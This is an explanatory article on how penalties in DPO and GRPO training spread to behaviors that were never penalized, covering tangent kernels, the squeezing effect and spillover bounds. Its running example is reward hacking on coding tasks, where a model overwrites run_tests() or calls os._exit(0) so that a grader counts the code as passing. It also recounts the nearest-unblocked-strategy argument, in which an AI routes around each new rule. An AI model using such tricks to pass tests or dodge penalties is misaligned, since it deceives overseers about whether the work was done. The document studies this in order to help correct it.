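# Which behaviors a training penalty suppresses: the role of representational similarity

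## What a penalty does to behavior it never touched

Developers of language models correct unwanted behavior partly by penalizing it. During training, a grader marks a response as bad, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make that response less likely. Because the same parameters produce every other response, some behaviors that nobody penalized also become rarer, and others become more common. One account explains which behaviors change, and in which direction, by representational similarity, meaning how close two inputs or responses are in the model's internal vectors rather than how similar their wording is.

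A penalty's side effects matter most in reward hacking, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines as earning high reward without completing the intended task. A developer who discovers one way of doing this, or loophole, can penalize it but can rarely list all the others. If the penalty also suppresses the unlisted loopholes, the developer doesn't need to penalize each one separately. If it pushes the model toward them, the model replaces a hack that the grader detects with one that it misses.

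### A coding model with three options

Suppose a model must write a Python function, and a grading program runs tests on the function and gives a reward if they pass. The model can solve the problem honestly, overwrite the test function with one that always passes, or end the program before any test runs, with a status code that the grader counts as success.

Both hacks come from documented cases. *SimHack* (2026) describes a training environment built on medium and hard programming exercises. The prompt names the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but never shows it, so the model can write its own version, which the environment then runs. The reward is 0.5 if the code compiles, plus 3 if it passes either the real tests or the model's own. An honest solution and a successful overwrite both earn 3.5, so the reward does not favor honesty. The early exit appears in *Reward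 Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), where a solution begins with os._exit(0), which kills the test process before it checks anything.

In the running example the developer has noticed the overwriting and penalizes it. Nobody has noticed the early exit, which still earns full reward. It is an alternative loophole, and the question is what the penalty on overwriting does to its probability. (Real responses can mix the options: *SimHack* has a separate category for code that passes the real tests and also contains a rigged run_tests(). The example leaves such mixtures aside.)

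### From hidden state to probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the network turns the prompt and the text so far into a vector called the hidden state, $h$. Every token $v$ in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, the unembedding vector $w_v$. The inner product of the two is the token's logit, a raw score $z_v = \langle w_v, h \rangle$. The softmax function then converts all the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

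$$\pi(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model, viewed as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to each prompt, is called a policy.

Two responses to the same prompt may begin with the same text and then diverge. The first differing tokens are predicted from the same hidden state, because everything before them is identical, so only their unembedding vectors distinguish them. From the next token on, the hidden states differ too. Similarity between responses can therefore mean similar unembedding vectors or similar hidden states, depending on the token position.

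A first calculation can treat each of the three behaviors as a single option with one logit. The starting logits below are invented. The last two columns show the effect of a penalty that lowers the logit of overwriting by 1, first with the other logits fixed and then with the logit of exiting also falling by 1.

| Option | Starting logit | Starting probability | Only overwriting's logit falls | Exiting's logit falls too |
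|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve honestly | 2 | 66.5% | 78.7% | 84.4% |
| Overwrite the tests | 1 | 24.5% | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| Exit early | 0 | 9.0% | 10.7% | 4.2% |

The early exit's probability rises if its logit stays the same, because the probabilities must sum to one, but falls by more than half if its logit drops along with the penalized one. Which column is more accurate depends on how a real update changes the logits of unpenalized behaviors.

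### How DPO and GRPO produce a negative gradient

The gradient of a quantity is the list of rates at which it changes as each parameter changes. To make a response more likely, an algorithm computes the gradient of its log-probability and moves the parameters $\theta$ a small distance along it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step, and $A$ is a weight. A positive $A$ reinforces the response, while a negative $A$ reverses the step and makes the response less likely. Researchers call this reversed update a negative gradient. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) models it as ordinary training with a negative learning rate.

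Plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good examples, has no negative weights. Two widely used methods do.

The first is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human preferences. Its training data are pairs: for a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The method compares the current policy with a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and defines an implicit reward for any response, $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\beta$ controls how far the policy may stray from the reference. For one pair, the parameters then move in the direction

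$$\beta \, \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big) \, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The second term in the square brackets is the negative gradient. The factor in front uses the logistic function $\sigma$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When training starts from the reference copy, both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is one half. It approaches 1 if the policy shifts toward the rejected response and 0 as the policy shifts toward the preferred one, so the penalty fades once the model has learned the pair. In the running example, the honest solution would be $y_w$ and the overwrite $y_l$. The early exit does not appear in the formula, so any change in its probability is a side effect.

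The second method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is a form of reinforcement learning: the model samples a group of responses to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and each response receives an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, write it as

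$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token in the response gets the same advantage. A response with a negative advantage gets a negative gradient, even if its reward was merely zero. As Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, all that counts is the value of a response relative to its peers from the same prompt.

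Suppose that in a group of eight responses, five solve the problem and three overwrite the tests. Before the developer intervenes, all eight earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The developer then changes the grader to give overwriting a reward of 0 and everything else a reward of 1. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each honest solution gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each overwrite about −1.29. If one of the five had been an early exit instead, it would also have received +0.77. The size of the penalty depends on how many responses in the group overwrite the tests. A single overwrite among eight gets −2.65, while seven get only −0.38 each.

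Developers could avoid negative gradients by reinforcing good responses and ignoring bad ones, but performance would suffer. In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO outperformed a method that reinforced all correct answers equally and ignored incorrect ones. When Deng and colleagues set all negative advantages to zero for one small mathematics model, its average performance dropped by 1.3%.

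### Two expectations about the early exit

The first expectation is that penalizing one behavior also suppresses similar ones. Training on one example changes a network's output on others, mostly in a sensible direction, or deep learning would not work. According to a short reply to the LessWrong forum post *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, an update on one datapoint shifts other datapoints in a similar way if their hidden activations are similar. The reply bases this on the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how far training on one input moves the output on another, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). In the example, overwriting the tests and exiting before they run are both attacks on the grader. If the model's internal vectors reflect this similarity, a training step that makes one less likely should make the other less likely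 too.

This application goes further than the forum reply, which was about generalization broadly, where training on one input helps with another. Here the update is negative, and the two behaviors compete for probability on the same prompt. The argument also holds only if the two hacks are close in the model's vectors, and hacks that seem similar to a programmer may not be. The honest solution may be close to both hacks, since it answers the same problem and may share most of its code with them.

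Eliezer Yudkowsky described the opposite expectation in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment. Suppose a decision criterion ranks $X$ highest, and the designers add a penalty $P$ to exclude it. The new top choice may be $X'$, the option most similar to $X$ that does not trigger $P$. In the article's illustration, an AI with the goal of making humans happy plans to give people heroin. When the programmers penalize that, the AI turns to cocaine. When they penalize every known drug, it looks into inventing a new one. After further patches, it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily. Each plan is the smallest change that gets around the latest rule. In the coding example, $X$ is the overwrite, $P$ is the grader's new check, and $X'$ is the early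 exit.

Yudkowsky's claim applies only under three conditions. First, a search blocked at $X$ must be able to find an $X'$ that meets the same criterion that favored $X$. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbors of $X$. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition, because one can forbid the center square and be sure that no other square is secretly equivalent. Third, the designers must lack an exact specification of what they want. The coding example seems to meet all three conditions. Reinforcement learning is a search, since it tries out responses and reinforces whatever earns reward, and the space of Python programs is rich. An exact specification of a correct solution may exist for a small exercise, but the grader does not apply it.

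A commenter named Paul objected that the argument mostly counts against one kind of design, a system that maximizes an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions, which he thought unworkable anyway. According to the reply, the disagreement was about whether advanced agents will be consequentialists, or will maximize anything at all over a rich space. The article's penalty differs somewhat from those used in present practice, because it is a term in a utility function that an agent then optimizes from scratch. DPO and GRPO instead change a network's parameters a little at a time, which also affects whatever else those parameters do.

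Under the first expectation, penalizing one hack also suppresses another if the model represents the two with similar vectors. Under the second, the model can replace the penalized hack with another that achieves similar results. If two hacks are similar in both ways, the unpenalized one should become less common under the first expectation and more common under the second.

They also disagree about what a few labeled examples can convey. Arbital acknowledges the intuition that an agent should generalize from a handful of bad cases, but argues that it is misleading. The word "poisonous" seems simple only because human thought has already compressed an extremely complicated set of molecules into one concept. A network without a similar concept would have to learn the boundary of that set piece by piece. But a language model trained on human writing may well have acquired something like the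 concept of cheating on a test. If so, a penalty on one form of cheating could act on that concept and affect the other forms, though this needs to be tested experimentally.

### One update, a whole run, and new inputs

Part of the apparent conflict comes from running together questions about different stretches of time and different inputs.

The narrowest question concerns a single update. If a model with fixed starting parameters receives one penalty for one overwritten test, how much does the log-probability of the early exit change? *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) asks more generally how the prediction for an input $x'$ changes after the model trains on a pair $(x, y)$. For a small step, calculus gives a good approximation, and the change is also easy to measure. Deng and colleagues measured it for correct answers to mathematics problems by resetting the model before each problem,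 performing one GRPO update, and recording how the log-probability of the correct answers had changed. The tangent-kernel intuition is a claim about single updates like these.

A training run chains together hundreds or thousands of such updates, and its outcome need not resemble the effect of any one of them. Each update alters the policy that generates the next group of responses. The hidden states drift, so two hacks that started close together may move apart. Meanwhile, the grader keeps rewarding every early exit it fails to detect. Nearest unblocked strategy is a claim about where this process ends up, so it could be right even if every penalty on overwriting also made exiting slightly less likely. The effect of penalties can also change during training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of DPO and tracked how each moved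 a model toward or away from chosen endpoints. The half that penalizes rejected responses moved the model away from endpoints outside the training distribution early in training and toward them later. It had no clear effect of this kind for endpoints inside the distribution.

A developer who sees that the model no longer exits early on the training problems also wants to know what it will do on inputs that training never included, such as a customer's repository with a different programming language and grader. If a hack starts to come back on the training problems, it will show up in the samples, where someone may notice it. On new inputs, the model's behavior depends entirely on how earlier updates carried over. For example, a JavaScript project has no `os._exit(0)` to call, but it has its own command for ending a process, and no penalty in the Python exercises ever applied to that command.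 The forum post that drew the tangent-kernel reply is a dialogue about an extreme version of this problem, the question of whether good behavior in AI systems weak enough to correct will persist once they are too strong for anyone to correct.

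## How one gradient step changes other outputs

One small penalty on overwriting can also move the logit of exiting early, and we can estimate how far using only the gradients of the two outputs. This estimate works for any network whose outputs vary smoothly with its parameters.

### The tangent kernel

Take a network that computes a single number $f(x)$ from an input $x$. Training on $x$ uses a loss $L$, a number that grows as the output gets worse, and moves the parameters a small distance against its gradient. By the chain rule, this step is

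$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \, L'(f(x)) \, \nabla_\theta f(x)$$

where $L'$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output. On another input $x'$, the step changes the output by roughly its inner product with that output's own gradient:

$$\Delta f(x') \approx \langle \nabla_\theta f(x'), \Delta\theta \rangle = -\eta \, L'(f(x)) \, \langle \nabla_\theta f(x'), \nabla_\theta f(x) \rangle$$

The inner product at the end is the tangent kernel, $K(x', x)$. It is large and positive if the parameter changes that raise the output on $x$ also raise it on $x'$. It is zero if the two outputs depend on different parameters, or if the effects of the shared parameters cancel. If it is negative, raising one output lowers the other.

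The approximation leaves out terms proportional to $\eta^2$. Ren (2025) argues in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that these terms are negligible for one step, because learning rates are small and developers usually cap the size of the gradient, but that they can matter over a long training run.

### Three factors

A language model computes a whole vector of logits, one for each token, so the kernel becomes a matrix. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ measures how far a push on the logit of token $b$ at $x$ moves the logit of token $a$ at $x'$. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the change in the log-probabilities of all tokens at $x'$ after one step of training on token $y$ at $x$ as

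$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \; \mathcal{A}(x') \; \mathcal{K}(x', x) \; \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

The script $\mathcal{A}$ is a matrix unrelated to the advantage $A$. The factors are easiest to follow from right to left, starting with the training example.

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at $x$, and it sets the direction and strength of the push. When training reinforces $y$, it equals $\pi(\cdot \mid x) - e_y$, where $e_y$ is a vector with 1 for token $y$ and 0 for every other token. In the coding example, the model solves honestly with probability 66.5%, overwrites with 24.5% and exits early with 9.0%. Reinforcing the overwrite would give $\mathcal{G} = (0.665, -0.755, 0.090)$. Because the formula has a minus sign in front, this pushes overwriting up and the other two down. A penalty reverses every sign, giving $\mathcal{G} = e_y - \pi(\cdot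 \mid x) = (-0.665, 0.755, -0.090)$, so it pushes overwriting down and the other two up in proportion to their probabilities.

The weights that DPO and GRPO attach to a response multiply $\mathcal{G}$ and don't change the other two factors. In a step on a single response, doubling the penalty therefore doubles all of its side effects, but doesn't change which behaviors it affects or in which direction.

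When training rewards a token $y$, its entry in $\mathcal{G}$ shrinks to zero as the token's probability approaches 1, so the reinforcement weakens as it succeeds. When training penalizes $y$, the entry is $1 - \pi_y$, which grows as the token becomes rarer, so something else has to stop the penalty. In DPO, the logistic factor does this once the model has learned the pair. In GRPO, the updates stop when the model no longer samples the response.

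The tangent kernel $\mathcal{K}$ determines how a gradient step on $x$ affects the output on $x'$. It is the same for a reward and a penalty, so if reinforcing a behavior on $x$ would also strengthen it on $x'$, penalizing it on $x$ would weaken it on $x'$.

$\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It equals $I - \mathbf{1}\pi(\cdot \mid x')^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. It subtracts the average change over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities at $x'$, from the change in each logit. The subtraction is necessary because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A token whose logit rises can therefore lose probability if the average rises more.

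For whole responses, Ren and Sutherland treat the prompt and the text so far as the input. The change at each position of the observed response is then a sum of contributions from every position of the trained response. DPO has two such sums with opposite signs, one for the preferred response and one for the rejected response.

### Training on a handwritten 4

Ren and Sutherland illustrated the formula with LeNet, a small image-recognition network, and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They trained the network for one step on a correctly labeled 4 and compared its predictions before and after. The probability of "4" rose for another image of a 4, and also for a similar-looking 9, where it was the wrong answer. The predictions for a 0, which looks quite different, barely changed. The training step was the same in all three cases, but the kernel was much larger for the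 9 than for the 0.

Over many steps these effects add up. During training the network gave extra probability to "9" on images of 4s, with similar increases for the pairs 5 and 3, and 8 and 5. Ren reports that these increases gradually disappear as training converges, which makes sense because the training set also contains many correctly labeled 9s. Nothing similar corrects the side effects of a penalty unless the developer also trains on the affected behavior.

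With the sign of $\mathcal{G}$ reversed, penalizing the answer "4" on a 4 would make "4" less likely on similar 9s. This suggests that penalizing an overwrite on one coding exercise should reduce overwriting on similar exercises. It does not show that exiting early becomes less likely, because an early exit is a different output, often on the same input, while the MNIST example involves the same output on a different input. Whether raising or lowering the probability of one output changes that of another depends on the entries of $\mathcal{K}$ that connect different tokens.

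### The output layer on its own

Suppose that training changes only the unembedding vectors and leaves all hidden states as they are. The logit of token $a$ at $x$ is $\langle w_a, h \rangle$, and the gradient of the log-probability of token $y$ with respect to the vector $w_a$ is

$$\nabla_{w_a} \log \pi(y \mid x) = (\mathbf{1}[a = y] - \pi_a(x)) \, h$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a = y]$ is 1 if $a$ is the token $y$ and 0 otherwise. A penalty of weight 1 moves each $w_a$ by $-\eta$ times this gradient. In another context $x'$, with hidden state $h'$, the logit of $a$ is $\langle w_a, h' \rangle$ and therefore changes by

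$$\Delta z_a(x') = -\eta \, \langle h, h' \rangle \, (\mathbf{1}[a = y] - \pi_a(x))$$

The change in the logits at the new context $x'$ depends on $x'$ only through the overlap $\langle h, h' \rangle$. If the hidden states are perpendicular, the logits at $x'$ do not change. If they overlap, the logit of the penalized token $y$ falls by $\eta \langle h, h' \rangle (1 - \pi_y(x))$, and the logit of every other token $a$ rises by $\eta \langle h, h' \rangle \pi_a(x)$.

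The table applies this to the coding example with invented values, again treating each behavior as a single token. The developer penalizes an overwrite on an exercise where the model has the probabilities given above, then looks at two other exercises, both with $\eta \langle h, h' \rangle = 0.1$. On the first, the model has the same probabilities as on the penalized exercise. On the second, which is harder, the probabilities are 10% for an honest solution, 40% for an overwrite and 50% for an exit.

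| Option | Change in logit, both exercises | Change in log-probability, similar difficulty | Change in log-probability, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve honestly | +0.067 | +0.040 | +0.086 |
| Overwrite the tests | −0.076 | −0.102 | −0.056 |
| Exit early | +0.009 | −0.018 | +0.028 |

The logit of exiting rises by the same small amount on both exercises, but its probability falls on one and rises on the other. On the exercise of similar difficulty, the honest solution already has most of the probability and its logit rises the most, which raises the average by 0.027. The logit of exiting rises by less than this, so its probability falls, a mild case of the squeezing effect. On the harder exercise, overwriting has much more weight in the average, which falls by 0.019, so the probability of exiting rises.

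Each token has its own unembedding vector, so in the output layer a penalty on one token affects the others only through the softmax. When the overlap is positive, the logit of every unpenalized token rises. If the two hacks begin with different tokens, the output layer alone can't lower the logit of exiting where they diverge, however similar the hacks are. Suppression would have to spread between them through another mechanism.

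### When the hidden states move too

Ordinary training also changes the layers below the output layer, and with them the hidden states. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, splits the kernel accordingly:

$$\mathcal{K}(x', x) = \underbrace{\langle h', h \rangle \, I}_{\text{representation part}} + \underbrace{W J(x') \, J(x)^\top W^\top}_{\text{gradient part}}$$

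The rows of $W$ are the unembedding vectors, and $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the hidden state at $x$ with respect to all parameters below the output layer. The representation part is the output-layer effect just described. Because it contains an identity matrix, a push on one token moves only that token's logit. The gradient part can move all logits, because they all depend on the hidden state.

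A penalty on $y$ pushes the hidden state at $x$ away from $w_y$ and toward $\bar w$, the average of all unembedding vectors weighted by their probabilities. How much of this push reaches the hidden state at $x'$, and in what direction, depends on the product $J(x') J(x)^\top$. In a real network this is a complicated matrix. Replacing it by a positive number $c$ times the identity gives a simple approximation for the gradient part:

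$$\Delta z_a(x') \approx -\eta \, c \, \langle w_a, \, w_y - \bar w \rangle$$

An unpenalized token's logit can now fall along with that of $y$ if its unembedding vector points in a similar direction to $w_y - \bar w$. In the coding example, the output-layer update raises the logit of exiting by only $0.09 \, \eta \langle h, h' \rangle$, because exiting was unlikely on the penalized exercise. The logit falls overall if $c \, \langle w_{\text{exit}}, w_{\text{overwrite}} - \bar w \rangle$ is larger than $0.09 \, \langle h, h' \rangle$. If one internal feature, such as an intention to avoid the tests, contributes to the logits of both hacks, a penalty on one hack can weaken that feature and lower both logits.

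The two parts also differ in how well they distinguish one context from another. Tomihari compared the hidden states of different samples by their cosine similarity, the inner product after scaling both vectors to length 1. The mean was 0.606 for the openly available language model Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 for Qwen2.5-3B, also openly available. The lowest values were 0.247 and 0.042, so no pair had a negative overlap. Tomihari proves that if no overlap is negative, the representation part of a positive update favors the sampled token over all others in every context. For a penalty, this part pushes the sampled token down the most wherever the overlap is positive. A penalty on the first token of an overwrite would therefore discourage the same token in unrelated programs, though less strongly where the overlap is small.

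Tomihari concludes that useful learning relies mainly on the gradient part of the kernel. In one experiment, Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO to write responses that a reward model rated highly, but at first froze everything except the unembedding matrix, which left only the representation part of the kernel. The reward hardly improved until Tomihari unfroze the other layers, and then it rose sharply. The result fits the theory, but training a small fraction of the parameters might have achieved little in any case. The experiment also measured how well the model learned to earn reward, not how far a penalty spread.

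### From infinitely wide networks to real ones

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to explain how very wide networks learn. In a network of ordinary size, the kernel depends on the parameters, so it is random at the start and changes with every update. They proved that in fully connected networks with random Gaussian starting parameters, the randomness and the change vanish as the layers become infinitely wide. The kernel then depends only on the depth of the network, the nonlinear function in its units and the spread of its starting parameters. Since the kernel stays fixed, one can work out in advance how training on any example will change the output on every other input.

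A network can learn while its kernel stays the same. As the layers get wider, each hidden unit changes less during training, but there are enough units that their combined change still affects the output. The formula for the limiting kernel already has one term for learning in the last layer and another for learning in the layers below, much like Tomihari's split.

In the infinite-width limit, the kernel for each pair of inputs is a single number multiplied by the identity matrix, so a push on one output never directly moves another. The lower layers do learn, but the output weights are random and independent of each other, so the effects of that learning across different outputs cancel on average. Such a network can treat two *inputs* as similar but not two *outputs*. In a trained language model, the unembedding vectors are far from independent. The mechanism by which a penalty on overwriting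 could lower the logit of exiting, an alternative loophole, depends on this structure, which the infinite-width limit lacks.

For real networks, researchers compute the same inner products from the current parameters and call the result the empirical tangent kernel. The formula for one small step needs only this kernel, but adding up many steps with the same kernel also requires the gradients of the outputs to stay roughly constant. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) extends the infinite-width theory to pretrained networks and identifies conditions under which this holds. The most important is that the new task must resemble what the model learned in pretraining. For instance, a model can classify a film review by filling in the blank in "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible", and a good pretrained model needs only a slight adjustment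 to do this. Malladi and colleagues observed kernel-like behavior in 8 of the 14 classification tasks they tried. Ren and Sutherland make the weaker assumption that the relative influence of one example on the others is fairly stable.

### How Adam and low-rank adapters change the kernel

The formulas so far describe plain gradient descent. Most developers of language models use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update of each parameter by a running average of its recent gradients. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training with a small learning rate, this comes close to using only the sign of each gradient entry, so that every parameter moves by the same distance, up or down. The kernel for this rule is

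$$K_{\text{sign}}(x', x) = \langle \nabla_\theta f(x'), \; \text{sign}(\nabla_\theta f(x)) \rangle$$

The kernel for the sign rule is not symmetric, unlike the ordinary tangent kernel. Suppose a network has two parameters, the gradient on $x$ is $(3, 0.1)$, and the gradient on $x'$ is $(-0.1, 3)$. Their inner product is zero, so under plain gradient descent, training on one input does not change the output on the other. Under the sign rule, a step that raises the output on $x$ moves the parameters in the direction $(1, 1)$, which also raises the output on $x'$ by $2.9\eta$. A step that raises the output on $x'$ moves the parameters in the direction $(-1, 1)$, which *lowers* the output on $x$ by $2.9\eta$. An estimate based on the ordinary kernel can therefore get even the direction of a side effect wrong.

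A penalty still reverses the step, because the signs flip with the gradient. But if a batch contained only one penalized token, the size of the penalty would make no difference under the sign rule. In the output layer, the logits of all other tokens would rise by the same amount, whatever their probabilities, so exiting early would gain as much as solving honestly, rather than about a seventh as much. Real batches combine thousands of tokens whose gradients partly cancel, so their updates are less uniform. The sign rule also applies only to early training. Malladi and colleagues cite Littwin and Yang's result that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

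Many developers also save memory by training low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of the full network. They freeze a weight matrix, add to it the product of two much thinner matrices, one random and one zero at the start, and train only those two. The theory suggests that this does not limit the side effects, even though it restricts the update to far fewer directions. At the start of training, the adapter's gradient is a random projection of the full gradient, and random projections into enough dimensions approximately preserve inner products. Malladi and colleagues prove that with adapters of sufficient rank, the kernel on the training examples is, with high probability, almost the same as in full fine-tuning. The result is for plain gradient descent, and they consider it meaningful only where full fine-tuning would behave like a kernel method.

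This version adds an adapter to every weight matrix. Freezing the unembedding matrix instead removes the representation part of the kernel. A gradient step can then change other outputs only by changing the hidden states, and that part of the kernel is also the one that can connect different tokens.

### Why small updates still spread

Another hope is that a gentle enough update will stay local. A calculation with one training example shows the problem. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output on $x$ and $g'$ the gradient on $x'$. If the network is approximately linear in its parameters, the smallest parameter change that moves the output on $x$ by an amount $r$ is $r g / \lVert g \rVert^2$. It moves the output on $x'$ by

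$$r \, \frac{\langle g', g \rangle}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

The learning rate does not affect the size of the side effect relative to the desired change. Smaller steps take longer to produce the desired change, but the side effect is just as large by then.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a more general version. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on some other set of inputs, the evaluation distribution. The gradients on the fine-tuning examples span a set of directions in parameter space, called the tangent space. For each direction in it, one can ask how much a movement of length 1 changes the outputs on the evaluation distribution, measured as a root mean square. The smallest of these values is the tangent-space overlap, $\gamma$. Leaving out a scaling parameter, their bound is

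$$\text{spillover} \; \geq \; c \left( \frac{\gamma \, \lVert r_0 \rVert}{\sigma_{\max}} \right)^2$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $r_0$ is the vector of gaps between the old outputs and the new targets on the fine-tuning examples, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that a parameter movement of length 1 can change the outputs on those examples. The proof uses the facts that the parameters must move at least about $\lVert r_0 \rVert / \sigma_{\max}$ to close the gaps, and that almost all of this movement lies in the tangent space, where every direction affects the evaluation outputs.

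The theorem assumes that training minimizes squared error by gradient descent until the model fits the new targets. There must be far fewer examples than parameters, and the examples' gradients must be clearly independent of one another and change slowly as the parameters move. The targets must also be close enough to the old outputs that the parameters stay near their starting point. The theorem doesn't require infinite width or a particular architecture. Because $\gamma$ is the minimum over all directions, each additional example can only lower it, so the bound weakens as the training set grows. If $\gamma$ is zero, the theorem allows an update with no spillover.

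Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear regression and on a small network with one attention layer. They trained each model on two groups of artificial inputs, A and B, then changed the labels of a few examples from A, fine-tuned on those, and measured the change on B. This spillover was larger when the two groups shared more directions. A penalty on large parameter movements made the small network's parameters move much less, but spillover remained large when the groups overlapped heavily. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* also warns against judging an update by its size, since updates that move a model similar distances in parameter space can differ greatly in how much general ability is lost.

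In another test, the inputs in B were more widely spread and so further from A on average, yet spillover increased. Awasthi and colleagues take this as evidence that closeness of inputs cannot explain spillover. The test is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear model any parameter change has a bigger effect on bigger inputs. They acknowledge that their explanation still needs a detailed study of real language models.

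The theorem does not directly cover the penalties in DPO and GRPO. It assumes a squared error, which has a target value at which training can stop, whereas these penalties push log-probability down without setting a target. The bound is also the same whether the early exit becomes rarer or more common, because spillover is measured as a squared change.

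## Where the removed probability goes

Whether penalizing overwriting makes the other hack more or less likely depends only partly on how similar the two hacks are. The probabilities of the options at any one choice sum to one, so the other options must together gain whatever probability overwriting loses. They do not split it evenly, and some of them can lose probability too.

### The arithmetic of a single choice

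On the penalized exercise itself, the overlap between the hidden states is $\lVert h \rVert^2$, the squared length of $h$. If the three behaviors are again single tokens and training changes only the unembedding vectors, a penalty of weight 1 lowers the logit of the penalized option $y$ by $\eta \lVert h \rVert^2 (1 - \pi_y)$ and raises the logit of every other option $a$ by $\eta \lVert h \rVert^2 \pi_a$.

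To get the change in log-probability, subtract the average logit change, weighted by the probabilities. That average is

$$\sum_u \pi_u \Delta z_u = \eta \lVert h \rVert^2 \Big( \sum_{u \neq y} \pi_u^2 - \pi_y (1 - \pi_y) \Big) = \eta \lVert h \rVert^2 \Big( \sum_u \pi_u^2 - \pi_y \Big)$$

so for every option $a$ other than the penalized one,

$$\Delta \log \pi_a \approx \eta \lVert h \rVert^2 \Big( \pi_a + \pi_y - \sum_u \pi_u^2 \Big)$$

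The sum runs over all options, including $y$, and equals the probability that two independent samples from the policy pick the same option. It therefore measures how concentrated the policy is. It is 1/3 for three equally likely options and close to 1 when one option dominates. An unpenalized option gains probability if its probability plus the penalized option's probability exceeds the sum.

The table gives the changes when the developer penalizes overwriting, in units of $\eta \lVert h \rVert^2$. These are calculations, not experiments.

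| Starting probabilities (honest, overwrite, exit) | Honest | Overwrite | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | +0.36 | −0.24 | +0.36 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | +0.135 | −1.715 | −0.715 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | −0.715 | −1.715 | +0.135 |

In the first row, the model overwrites the tests most of the time, and the penalty makes exiting early more common. With $\eta \lVert h \rVert^2 = 0.1$, honest solving and exiting early would each rise from 20% to about 20.7%.

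In the second row, the model mostly solves the task honestly, and the same penalty makes exiting rarer because it raises the logit of solving honestly much more than the logit of exiting. The calculation includes no link between the two hacks, so a developer who sees both decline can't conclude that the model represents them as similar.

In the third row, honest solving and exiting swap roles, so the most likely option is now exiting, which is a loophole. Penalizing the other loophole makes exiting more likely and honest solutions less likely, because the softmax shifts probability toward whatever is already likely, whether or not the developer wants it.

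The sum of the squared probabilities can never exceed the largest probability, so the formula implies that penalizing the most likely option raises the probability of every other option. If we consider only the output layer, the first penalties on a well-established hack therefore make all the alternatives more likely, including other loopholes.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland call the movement of probability toward the top option the squeezing effect. For a softmax classifier with fixed features, they prove that a penalty of any size lowers the probability of the penalized option and raises that of the most likely remaining option.

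How the probabilities of the other options change depends on the shape of the distribution. If all options start out equally likely, the others share the removed probability equally. Otherwise, likely options tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The more peaked the distribution, the fewer options gain, until only the top one does. A larger learning rate or a longer feature vector amplifies these effects. Only the equal split is guaranteed, and the other patterns are trends.

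Ren and Sutherland illustrated where the removed probability goes with a small classifier that had 50 classes and random features. When every class had a probability of about 2%, penalizing class 42 spread its probability evenly over the others. They then used a distribution in which classes 5 to 11 were likely and class 11 was the most likely. Penalizing class 11 moved its probability mostly to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Penalizing class 42, which now had a probability of about 0.001%, raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10.

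Ren gives an intuition for why penalizing one option also pushes up the highest logit. The log-probability of the penalized option is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so an update can lower it by reducing that logit or by enlarging the denominator. The exponential function is steepest where it is already large, so raising the highest logit enlarges the denominator fastest. The gradient points in the direction of steepest change and therefore includes an upward push on the highest logit.

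### Why penalizing an unlikely response squeezes harder

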